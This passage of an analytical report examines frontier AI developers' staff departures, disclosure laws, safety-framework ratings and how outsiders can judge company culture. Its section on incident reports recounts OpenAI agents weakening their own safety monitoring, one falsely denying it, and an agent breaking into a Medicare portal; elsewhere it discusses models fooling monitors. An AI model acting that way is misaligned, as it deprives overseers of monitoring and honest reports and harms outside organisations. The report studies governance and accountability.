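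Brundage's complaint about publishing was moderate, but the economist Tom Cunningham went further when he left OpenAI in 2025. WIRED reported that he had told colleagues the economic research team was becoming an advocacy arm, and that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. OpenAI said it had widened the scope of that research. A list of the papers OpenAI declined to publish, with its reasons, would largely settle the dispute. Cunningham, like Benton, went to METR.

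**The company believed it had to lead in order to make AI safe.** Coxon and Zarkesh both make this charge against Anthropic, and Zarkesh explains how the belief could sustain itself:

1. Anthropic justifies building more powerful models partly by its distrust of whoever would otherwise lead.
2. The better its rivals look, the weaker this justification becomes.
3. Anthropic's staff, many of whom see themselves as altruists, therefore have a reason to keep thinking badly of their rivals.
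4. That distrust then makes it harder for the companies to agree to slow down together.

Zarkesh's test case is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well each model predicts text. Developers normally guard these figures, and he thinks they could help the companies agree on a pace. He sees the disclosure as an olive branch, though he admits that OpenAI may prefer a standard that favours its own models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's coverage, adds that he accused Amodei of dismissing an important OpenAI safety disclosure in a single sentence. He also recalled describing Anthropic's culture as a "hive mind" while he worked there.

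The argument identifies a real source of bias, and Coxon independently described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China. But a convenient belief can still be true, and OpenAI's threats to its former employees' equity would give a neutral observer some reason to distrust the company. People who resign have their own bias, because it is comforting to believe that a sacrifice was right, and Zarkesh says the months after he left strengthened his conviction.

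### How many people leave?

The best-known comparison of retention comes from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that also helps the startups it funds to recruit. Its 2025 report on technology jobs used online career profiles to estimate the share of each company's employees who were still there two years after joining. The last column shows these figures as a constant yearly rate.

| Company | Still there after two years | Implied loss per year |
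|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta, all staff | 64% | 20% |

SignalFire has an interest in publicising its data, though no obvious reason to favour Anthropic. Its figures don't cover xAI or separate resignations from dismissals, and they predate the hiring war of mid-2025 and the events of 2026.

If these rates still held and LinkedIn's mid-2026 employee counts were right, about 600 people would leave Anthropic in a year and about 1,900 would leave OpenAI. These are rough estimates because both companies have hired very quickly. On these estimates, the four people in the table above who left Anthropic in 2026 would be under 1% of the year's departures. Zarkesh himself writes that not many people leave Anthropic.

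SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as to move the other way. Concerns about safety may explain part of this, but Anthropic was also smaller and growing faster, so it had many jobs to fill and fewer people who could leave.

A company-wide turnover rate can hide heavy losses in a small team. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 30 people had once worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, and that only about 16 remained. He was a critic of the company and decided whom to include in the count, but he knew the people involved. He said they had given up individually, not in an organised walkout. Losing nearly half of such a group would matter even if OpenAI's overall turnover were ordinary.

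Founder retention differs more sharply between the companies. All seven of Anthropic's founders are still there. Only three of OpenAI's eleven founders remained at the end of 2024, and xAI lost half of its founders in less than three years. Anthropic's founders chose one another after working together at OpenAI, and that may be as good an explanation for their staying as anything about how they run the company.

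### People who join because they are worried

Some people also join these companies because they fear AI. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Douglas (2026) notes in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, lost both its chief executive and its head of worldview investigations, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, to Anthropic. Carlsmith wrote when he joined that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of playing a part in human extinction. Christiano had similar worries when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

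These people hold views about the danger close to Benton's and Coxon's but made the opposite decision about where to work. Joining a company is therefore no better evidence in its favor than leaving is evidence against it.

### Should worried staff leave?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, urges safety-minded staff to leave. He argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing the AI race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admits that he played down the risks for years so he could continue work he loved, and suspects that others are doing the same.

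Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He told readers that it lacked "time, and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. His interest in recruiting does not make him wrong. He also conceded that staff at the companies have far more information and resources than outsiders do.

Three weeks later, the blogger Scott Alexander made the fullest case for staying. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues against the view that people and companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness, which he calls "SURA". Alexander agrees that a global pause would be best but doubts that governments will achieve one. If they don't, he thinks the least bad fallback is for the companies that take alignment seriously to be ahead. They would then stop and use their lead for alignment research, with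 the help of AI systems almost as capable as superintelligence, and release a model only when less careful competitors were about to catch up. That plan needs companies with good safety teams, and a mass resignation would remove those teams.

His argument is strongest for someone who works on safety. If a researcher who looks for dangerous behaviour quits, the company will probably train the same model anyway, perhaps with someone less worried checking it. She would also lose her access to the evidence and her chance to persuade colleagues. The argument is weaker for someone like Coxon, whose research made models more capable. When such a person leaves, the company slows down somewhat, at least until it finds a replacement.

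In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the fallback may account for a large share of humanity's chances, but denies that one more resignation would damage it. He argues that a few departures leave most of a safety team in place and can raise enough alarm to help both plans. Coxon's case is good evidence that a departure can attract attention. But Hubinger's support made the story much stronger, and he could speak for current staff only because he had not left.

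In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the reasoning behind the fallback. He points out that this reasoning has the same structure as an openly nationalist argument for winning the race: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good people, so we must build it first. Every competitor can make this argument, and if they all act on it, they will all speed up. Alexander could answer that some companies are more careful than others, but staff would still have to judge whether this is true of their own employer, and Zarkesh thinks they do this badly.

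Employees considering resignation do not get neutral advice. Douglas argues that the AI safety field has a built-in preference for working with the companies, because the companies provide mentors, jobs and, through their employees' wealth, an increasing share of the field's funding. Junior researchers may hesitate to criticise a company they hope to join. Many employees who stay seem to have no plan. In a TIME interview reprinted by The Bhutanese, Coxon described colleagues who accepted that the race would happen and tried to make their own work as safe as they could.

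The case for staying depends most on whether a leading company would stop and use its lead to work on safety. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is a small sign that it might. But the company's written policy contains no promise to stop in a close race with careless competitors. A researcher who stays because of Alexander's argument could decide in advance what she expects Anthropic to do with a lead, and by when, and resign if it doesn't.

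## How much do the developers disclose about their own governance?

Frontier AI developers publish a lot about their governance rules but very little about particular decisions. For example, OpenAI has published which committee reviews a dangerous model, and Anthropic has published which officer approves one. But no developer routinely publishes what its safety advisers recommended, how its directors voted, or how often management rejected advice to wait. Much of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from lawsuits, leaks and regulators.

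| Information | How it became public |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and system cards | Developers chose to publish them; since January 2026 California has required much of their content |
| OpenAI's policy on raising concerns | OpenAI chose to publish it |
| The voting power of Anthropic's founders | Securities law required a prospectus |
| OpenAI's power to cancel former employees' equity | Former employees leaked the documents |
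| Sutskever's memo about Altman | Musk's lawsuit |
| How often OpenAI's safety committee has objected to a release | Still confidential |

### What the law requires

In their 2025 report for California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry. They recommended more disclosure, with independent checks on what companies disclose. The state's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires disclosure but does not make developers hire outside evaluators. An Illinois law goes further by requiring independent audits.

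Under SB 53, a large developer's safety framework must describe the internal governance practices that put it into effect. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law largely lets developers decide how much detail to give. A developer could probably comply by naming a responsible officer without explaining what happens when that officer and the chief executive disagree.

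The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but a company can sign it to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral as signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta declined to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have taken no public position.

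| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule |
| Models used inside the company | Quarterly risk summaries to the state | Confidential quarterly risk summaries to the state | A description of internal use in each model report |

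Much of this information goes to officials rather than the public. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from its public records law, and signatories of the EU code send their frameworks and model reports to the European AI Office. Chinese developers also file information about their models with regulators, but outsiders learn little from these filings about who makes decisions inside the companies.

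California and New York also define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An AI agent that breaks into another organisation's computers and injures nobody may fall outside the definition.

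### Late and missing documents

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by early 2025. Twelve had done so when a team mostly from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, assessed the frameworks. The team's paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), lists six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu. Those two still had not by June 2026.

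Developers have also released models before the documents that were supposed to come with them:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It described the first release as experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its draft framework had promised to share evaluation results. A card followed in August.

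When a model card is late, customers and critics can't use it to judge whether the model is safe before it is released. Google and OpenAI relied on labels they had applied themselves, "experimental" and "not frontier". SB 53 now requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model, so a developer with a gap like xAI's could be fined. The requirement doesn't cover models that a company only uses internally.

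xAI's case also shows why the timing matters. Stelling and colleagues note that its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the month after Grok 4, left those thresholds out. It also changed several firm commitments from "would" to "may", and xAI gave no clear justification. California's rule on explaining changes should make this harder to do quietly.

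### OpenAI's incident reports

OpenAI published an unusual amount about its own failures in 2026. By 16 October it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. The company admitted it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

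OpenAI's incident reports are embarrassing, which makes them more credible than a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously. They also make OpenAI look worse than a competitor that had similar incidents and published nothing. But many came out months after the events, and OpenAI chose which cases to include, so a count of published incidents can't show which developer has had the most.

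The most serious delay followed a breach in June, when an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By contrast, OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face in the month it happened.

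SB 53 might not have helped Australia. Nobody was reported hurt, so the breach would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report to California, not Australia. The deadline would have started only when OpenAI discovered the breach, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can report a breach long after it happens without breaking the rule.

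That spring, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had "no written requirement to notify any external body" of serious incidents. The answer presumably described OpenAI's own policies, since California's law already applied. A policy of promptly notifying the owner of an affected system would cover cases the law does not.

The American developers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not say which members or what kind of incident was involved. The agreement may well make the companies safer, but the public can't tell how well it works.

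### What a rating of safety frameworks measures

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and took marks off for vague language. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked it for consistency.

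Anthropic came first overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers held a young industry to the standards of industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. Most companies could therefore improve their governance commitments a great deal by adopting ones that other companies have already made.

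Most frameworks did explain how the company decides whether to proceed with a model. They were much weaker on who can challenge the decision:

- Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail.
- Seven companies did not mention internal audits of AI risk.
- Only OpenAI and the Korean company Naver clearly gave a board-level committee oversight of these risks.
- None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

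Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for promising safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. Anthropic received 50%, largely because it requires regular training in information security. Such training is weak evidence that staff would stop a launch that worried them.

The ratings for speak-up culture are even harder to interpret. Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%. xAI scored 75% because it promised in its framework to protect employees who report breaches, including those who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI scored 25% because it mentioned a whistleblower policy in its framework without promising not to retaliate.

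xAI's score records a promise, and it would have been the same if every employee had been afraid to use it. Nothing in the score reflects how many people at xAI had raised a concern, what managers did about it, or whether those people kept their jobs. The missing Grok 4 card shows that the company did not always follow its own framework. OpenAI's low score doesn't establish that its staff were less free to speak either, because the researchers excluded separate policies and internal practice from the assessment.

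Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they published the quotation and reasoning behind each score so that readers can dispute it. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall and second on governance. The Anthropic policy they scored dates from May 2025, so its 34% does not reflect the company's later decision to drop its general promise to pause.

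### Two broader indexes

The latest *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June and sent it to seven outside experts, who graded the companies in six areas. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The table compares the grades for the two areas closest to this subject with the framework scores for governance.

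| Developer | Governance in the framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Governance and accountability (Future of Life Institute) | Information sharing (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 35% | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C- | B- |
| Meta | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | F | D |
| Alibaba | No framework | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | D- |

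xAI's framework scored slightly better on governance than Google DeepMind's or Meta's, but the experts gave xAI an F. They also reported that its framework names nobody with the authority to make decisions. Meta's whistleblowing policy looked reasonable to them, but they marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. This use of track records makes the index more informative about conduct than a rating of frameworks alone.

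The governance grade is still narrower than its name suggests. Three of its four items concern whistleblowing, and the fourth is the company's legal structure and mandate. On that item, the experts received a paragraph about Anthropic but only the words "For-profit company (part of Google)" about Google DeepMind. They could weight the items as they liked. Anthropic also received its B before its founders gained the voting rights to control most shareholder decisions.

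Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The institute couldn't verify what companies told it, and it concedes that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to document. It keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, and not every expert graded every area, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

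The institute also has its own policy goals. The items under information sharing include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the institute's open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. A company that is open about its governance could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's campaign.

The two ratings also overlap, because the institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence in preparing its material on safety frameworks. Anthropic's lead in both is therefore weaker evidence than leads in two separate investigations would be.

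Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, such as training data and effects. It covers much less about who controls the companies. The average score was 41, down 17 points from the year before. IBM scored 95, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26 and xAI 14. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29.

Part of the fall may come from changes to the index itself, because the researchers added new items and made several old ones harder. Companies that submit their own reports can also gain points by disclosing new information, but the researchers had to write the reports for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to take part, down from 74% in 2024, which is a sign of declining openness that doesn't depend on scoring.

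*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. The models the team assessed, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, are now well out of date. IBM's result is also a reason not to treat transparency as safety, because a company can describe a model thoroughly without making it safer.

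### Models used only inside the company

Models that a developer uses only internally get less outside scrutiny than released ones. In April 2026 Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, proposed a list of what companies should report about them:

- **Capabilities:** how the internal models differ from the public ones, and how much computing power they use.
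- **Use:** which tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tested if they can fool the monitors.
- **Governance:** which uses are forbidden, roughly how many staff have access and how senior they are, and what the company will do if a model behaves worryingly.

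Under the proposal, companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. The requirement would cover any model that does important research or engineering work inside the company, even if customers can use it too. Otherwise, a company could release a model and then stop reporting what it does internally.

Developers have a serious security objection to disclosing more. A precise description of a monitoring system could help a thief or a misaligned model avoid it. Details about computing power could also reveal a company's plans and push its competitors to move faster. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish only summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators through secure channels. This seems workable, since auditors in other industries routinely handle confidential material, and OpenAI has already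 publicly described how it monitors its internal coding agents.

The objection about reputation is harder to answer. A company may not want to admit that its models work with little supervision, or that its safeguards failed a test. That is a poor reason for secrecy, because regulators often most need the embarrassing facts. But if companies must report every bad result, they may not look as hard for problems. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidential reviews, but admit that these can't stop a regulator from disapproving of what it finds. Requiring companies to report which tests they ran and which they skipped would also make it harder for them to avoid bad results by not testing.

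They are less convincing when they argue that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can check written reports later. That deters a company only if someone can discover that a report is false, and they acknowledge that outsiders can rarely check a report on internal models without access to the models.

### Access for outside evaluators

Some developers have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. Outside evaluators with such access have found gaps in safeguards, which the companies had not made public.

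The value of an evaluation depends on its terms. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, and that other companies disclose little about their testers' independence or freedom to publish. Testers who hope to be hired again have a reason to be lenient, although payment doesn't make them dishonest and skilled work has to be funded.

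The timing of outside tests also matters. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of its flagship model finished only "after some period of broad internal use". The testers could still influence the public release, but OpenAI's staff had already been exposed to any risks the model posed inside the company. No other developer disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, so the others may have done no better.

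## What can an outsider reliably infer about a developer's culture?

An outsider can often establish what rules a frontier AI developer has and what it did in a particular case, but it is much harder to know how its staff think and behave from day to day. Researchers have tried to measure organisational culture from public material, but have had little success using those measurements to predict anything. Even surveys of staff have missed problems that caused accidents soon afterwards. Some kinds of evidence are still far better than others, and a single contract can justify a bigger change of mind than several angry resignations.

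### Three levels of culture

Much of the research on organisational culture builds on the work of Edgar Schein, a management scholar at MIT. Schein (1983), in *Organizational Culture*, defined it as the pattern of basic assumptions that a group develops while learning to cope with its problems. The assumptions have worked well enough for members to think them valid, so they teach them to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. Schein distinguished three levels:

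- **Visible arrangements** are what an observer can see or read, such as offices, charters, training materials and the way people behave.
- **Stated values** are the reasons people give for their behaviour, including reasons they would like to have and excuses they have come to believe.
- **Underlying assumptions** are beliefs that members take for granted so completely that they no longer notice them.

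At an AI developer, the safety framework is a visible arrangement, and "safety comes first" is a stated value. An underlying assumption might be that the company never moves a launch date once the chief executive has announced it. Schein thought an observer could recognise an assumption when members refused to discuss it, or treated the person who raised it as insane or ignorant. An outsider who only reads the company's documents does not see these reactions.

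Schein warned that visible arrangements are "easy to obtain but hard to interpret". For example, an outsider cannot tell from the existence of OpenAI's anonymous line for staff concerns whether the company opened it because managers wanted to hear bad news, because lawyers advised it, or because staff were too frightened to speak openly.

A group also needs time to form a culture. In Schein's account, its members must have faced serious problems together, seen how their solutions worked, and passed those solutions on to new members. Meta's Superintelligence Labs, for instance, can hardly have had a culture of its own in its first few months.

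### What investigators found at NASA

Accident investigators can read internal messages and question everyone involved, so their reports show how much an outsider would have missed. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven people on board, after a piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

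While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing. Managers refused and seemed more interested in who had asked than in whether the pictures were necessary. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an email in which he called the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible" and mentioned the posters all over NASA that read "If it's not safe, say so". He printed the email and showed it to one colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads. Other engineers told the investigators they had expected ridicule if they spoke up.

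A visitor to NASA would have seen the posters but not the email. They would also have learned that NASA set up a safety office after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam but asked almost no questions. Managers said afterwards that engineers had a duty to report their concerns. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that managers had failed to hear those concerns partly because of "their not asking or listening".

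The investigators also found an unwritten assumption that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe before managers would act, although the normal rule was that someone had to prove it safe. An earlier commission had found the same reversal in the lead-up to the Challenger accident, so it had survived, or returned after, many years of reform. Outsiders can sometimes detect this reversal at an AI developer from how the company treats an inconclusive test. One of Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing its general promise to pause was that its tests could not establish either that a model was dangerous or that it was safe.

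Accident reports are also biased, because investigators know the outcome and look for faults. The shuttle flew 87 missions between the two accidents, presumably with much the same culture, and if the foam had missed the wing, nobody would have read Rocha's email. The board also did not study organisations with similar habits but no accidents. Its report is strong evidence that a bad culture can stay hidden, but much weaker evidence of how often such a culture leads to disaster.

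### Do surveys and public data predict anything?

Staff surveys can give a misleading picture of a culture. *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) describes a survey of a Dutch air force helicopter squadron, taken a few weeks before one of its helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades. For each of 28 topics, aircrew chose which of five descriptions best fitted the squadron. Their answers rated it as very mature in how it balanced safety against the mission and how it dealt with rule-breaking, but the accident investigators named both as causes.

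In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen similarly compared a 2003 staff survey at Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, with the investigation of a gas blowout there in 2004. According to Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues, that survey also showed the opposite of what the investigators found.

"Inversely predict" is too strong a phrase for this evidence. Only 31 of the squadron's 76 members answered, and each study covers one accident. Because both studies started from an accident, neither could have found a survey whose favourable results were accurate. But the studies are a good reason not to be reassured if an AI developer announces that its staff feel free to speak.

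Researchers have also tried to measure culture without asking the staff anything, using employees' online reviews, annual reports, emails and company policies. Reader, Gillespie and colleagues (2020), in *Unobtrusive indicators of culture for organizations*, reviewed 35 articles that contained 135 such indicators:

| Test | Indicators that passed |
|---|---|
| Plausibly reflects values that a group shares | 81 |
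| Also has evidence of sound measurement or of a link to some outcome | 64 |
| Has evidence of both | 12 |

The 12 best indicators concerned cooperation and support among staff, attention to customers, and companies' focus on results. None concerned integrity, the quality closest to what outsiders want to know about AI developers, although researchers had proposed more indicators for it than for anything else. Also, two-thirds of all the indicators measured managers' values, which other staff may not share.

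Employee reviews have predicted some financial outcomes. Reader and colleagues report that Popadak analysed 1.8 million reviews and found that more talk of results went with a rise in a company's value in the short term and a fall in the long term. Moniz used more than 400,000 reviews and found that more talk of goals went with higher future earnings. Because these patterns come from large numbers of companies, an investor or regulator may learn very little from them about one company, even if the patterns are real.

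Counting words is a crude method because an employee may write about ethics whether the company behaves well or badly. Reader and colleagues add that online reviews may over-represent disgruntled employees, that people can manipulate the reviews, and that some reviewers may repeat a company's reputation instead of describing its practices.

Combining many indicators has not made inferences about culture reliable. Reader and Gillespie (2022), in *Developing a battery of measures for unobtrusive indicators of organisational culture*, used 83 indicators to measure eight aspects of culture at 312 large European companies. Only one aspect, customer focus, was linked to the companies' return on capital, and one link out of eight might be a coincidence. The indicators also clustered by data source. Employee reviews that mentioned integrity, for example, tended to agree with other employee reviews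 rather than with what executives said about integrity. Managers and employees probably experience the same company differently, so any single score for "the culture" of OpenAI or Google is doubtful.

The most encouraging results come from hospitals. *Stakeholders in safety* (Reader and Gillespie, 2020) examined 2,017 patper complaints from 59 British hospitals. The severity of the errors and neglect that patients described helped to explain differences in death rates, even after the study controlled for about 49,000 staff surveys and 243,000 staff incident reports. *Online patient feedback as a safety valve* (Gillespie and Reader, 2022) found a similar link for incidents that patients described online, many of which patients said had gone unnoticed or unresolved.

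Patients see a hospital's care directly but are not part of its culture. The nearest equivalents for an AI developer are its customers, outside evaluators with access to its models, and organisations that its agents have harmed. The comparison is imperfect because patients usually know when a hospital has hurt them, whereas Australia's government learned only months later that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare portal. The hospital studies also measured unsafe behaviour, not beliefs. Outsiders may do better to study what a company does rather than what its people believe.

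### Which evidence deserves most trust?

The ranking below is a judgement based mainly on what it would cost someone to mislead.

| Rank | Evidence | Level of culture it reaches | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sworn testimony and internal documents from lawsuits | Arrangements and values, and sometimes assumptions | Witnesses defend their own past conduct, and lawyers pick documents that help their side |
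| 2 | Filings that carry legal liability | Arrangements and stated values | Lawyers list every risk and leave out what the law does not require |
| 3 | Contracts | Arrangements | Lawyers copy standard terms, and the company may never enforce them |
| 4 | Named first-hand accounts | Stated values and behaviour, with hints of assumptions | The speaker saw one part of the company and may have a decision to justify |
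| 5 | Anonymous reports | The same as named accounts | Unhappy people talk more, and readers cannot check what they knew |
| 6 | Ratings | Arrangements and stated values | Companies earn marks for what they write down |
| 7 | Company statements | Stated values | The company wants to look good |

Highly ranked evidence is not relevant to every question. Anthropic's prospectus is an excellent source on who holds the votes, but it is almost useless for learning whether a junior researcher dares to contradict a founder. An anonymous employee may be the only person who can describe that.

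Sources within the same category can also differ in reliability. Sworn testimony is often less useful than a message written before anyone expected a lawsuit, and Musk's case against OpenAI produced both kinds of evidence. Even an honest witness can be wrong. In September 2001 a senior NASA official testified that the shuttle programme had reduced risk by more than a factor of five, and Columbia was lost less than 17 months later. OpenAI's embarrassing reports on its own agents deserve more trust than most company statements.

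Even careful ratings are among the weaker evidence of a developer's culture. Stelling and colleagues themselves suggest that the current frameworks may be more useful to companies managing their own risks than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

Comparing evidence about the same matter from two levels often helps. Reader and colleagues note that a gap between what an organisation claims to value and what it does can be especially revealing about its priorities. For example, OpenAI's anonymous line is more informative if compared with the exit agreements in force when it opened.

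### Illustration: the quieter company looks healthier

The number of employees who publicly criticize a company depends on how willing they are to speak as well as how many are unhappy. Suppose that at each of two companies, 500 of the 5,000 employees are unhappy with how it handles safety. If 20% of them dare to say so publicly at the first company and only 1% at the second, outsiders will see 100 critics at the first and five at the second. Someone judging by those counts would think the second company far healthier, although its staff are just as unhappy and much less willing to speak.

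This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the evidence we see is not a fair sample. The distortion can be very large. If all 5,000 people at the second company were unhappy, it would still have only 50 public critics, half as many as the first.

Hospital incident reports present the same problem, because a rise in reports may mean that care has become worse or that staff have become more willing to report. In Britain's National Health Service, staff tend to report more incidents where managers keep reports confidential and give feedback, and hospitals with more reports do not have significantly higher death rates.

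People may also stay silent because they trust managers to fix the problem or think that criticism would help a worse competitor, so a lack of critics is not evidence of fear either. OpenAI and Anthropic have many public critics among their current and former staff, while DeepSeek has almost none, but this doesn't show whether DeepSeek's employees are content. An outsider learns more from what happened to the people who did speak, and from whether staff say much more when they can do so anonymously.

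### Illustration: a resignation and a contract

Some evidence should change an outsider's mind much more than other evidence. Suppose someone begins with a 30% belief that a company punishes staff who object. The right size of the change depends on how likely the evidence would be if the company did punish them, compared with how likely it would be if the company didn't. (The probabilities here are again invented.)

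| Evidence | Probability if the company punishes objection | Probability if it does not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A critical resignation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 36% |
| A contract that threatens critics' equity | 0.3 | 0.02 | 87% |

The calculation, known as Bayes' rule, takes two steps for the resignation:

1. Multiply each starting belief by the matching probability. This gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for a company that punishes objection and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for one that does not.
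2. Divide the first result by the sum of both, so 0.27 ÷ 0.76 is about 36%.

For the contract, the same steps give 0.09 ÷ 0.104, or about 87%.

A public resignation is weak evidence that a developer punishes dissent, because someone will probably leave a large, controversial company with a public complaint however it treats dissent. A contract term that penalizes dissent is much stronger evidence because a tolerant company would hardly ever write one, even though most companies that punish dissent would not have one either.

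The weak point in this reasoning is the figure of 0.02. If lawyers often copied such terms from old templates without anyone noticing, perhaps one tolerant company in ten would have them, and the contract would raise the belief only to 56%. Altman defended OpenAI's exit agreements in a similar way, saying he had not known about the threat to vested equity. Internal documents showing who approved a term, and whether they understood it, are therefore almost as important as the term itself.

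A contract that contains no threat against objectors is only mildly reassuring. In this illustration, 70% of the companies that punish objection don't put the threat in writing, so an outsider who read a company's contracts and found no threat should lower the estimated probability that it punishes objection from 30% to about 23%.

#### Why ten resignations are not ten pieces of evidence

If each resignation were independent, five would raise the belief from 30% to 60%, and ten would raise it to 84%, nearly as high as the contract does. But people who resign from the same company often share a reason. A broken promise or a frightening new model can lead several to leave at once. They may be friends who have discussed the company for months, and they read one another's statements. Joe Benton's statement about leaving Anthropic was a response to Jacob Coxon's. Reporters also look harder for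 similar stories once the first has attracted attention.

If the first resignation made the other nine certain, those nine would add no evidence and the belief should stay at 36%. Real cases fall between this extreme and full independence. Complaints are closer to independent if they come from people in different teams, years apart, who describe different events. Specific complaints also deserve a separate calculation. If OpenAI had kept its promise, Jan Leike would have been much less likely to claim, as he did, that it denied his team computing power than to make a general statement of alarm.

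### Fortune on Anthropic's culture

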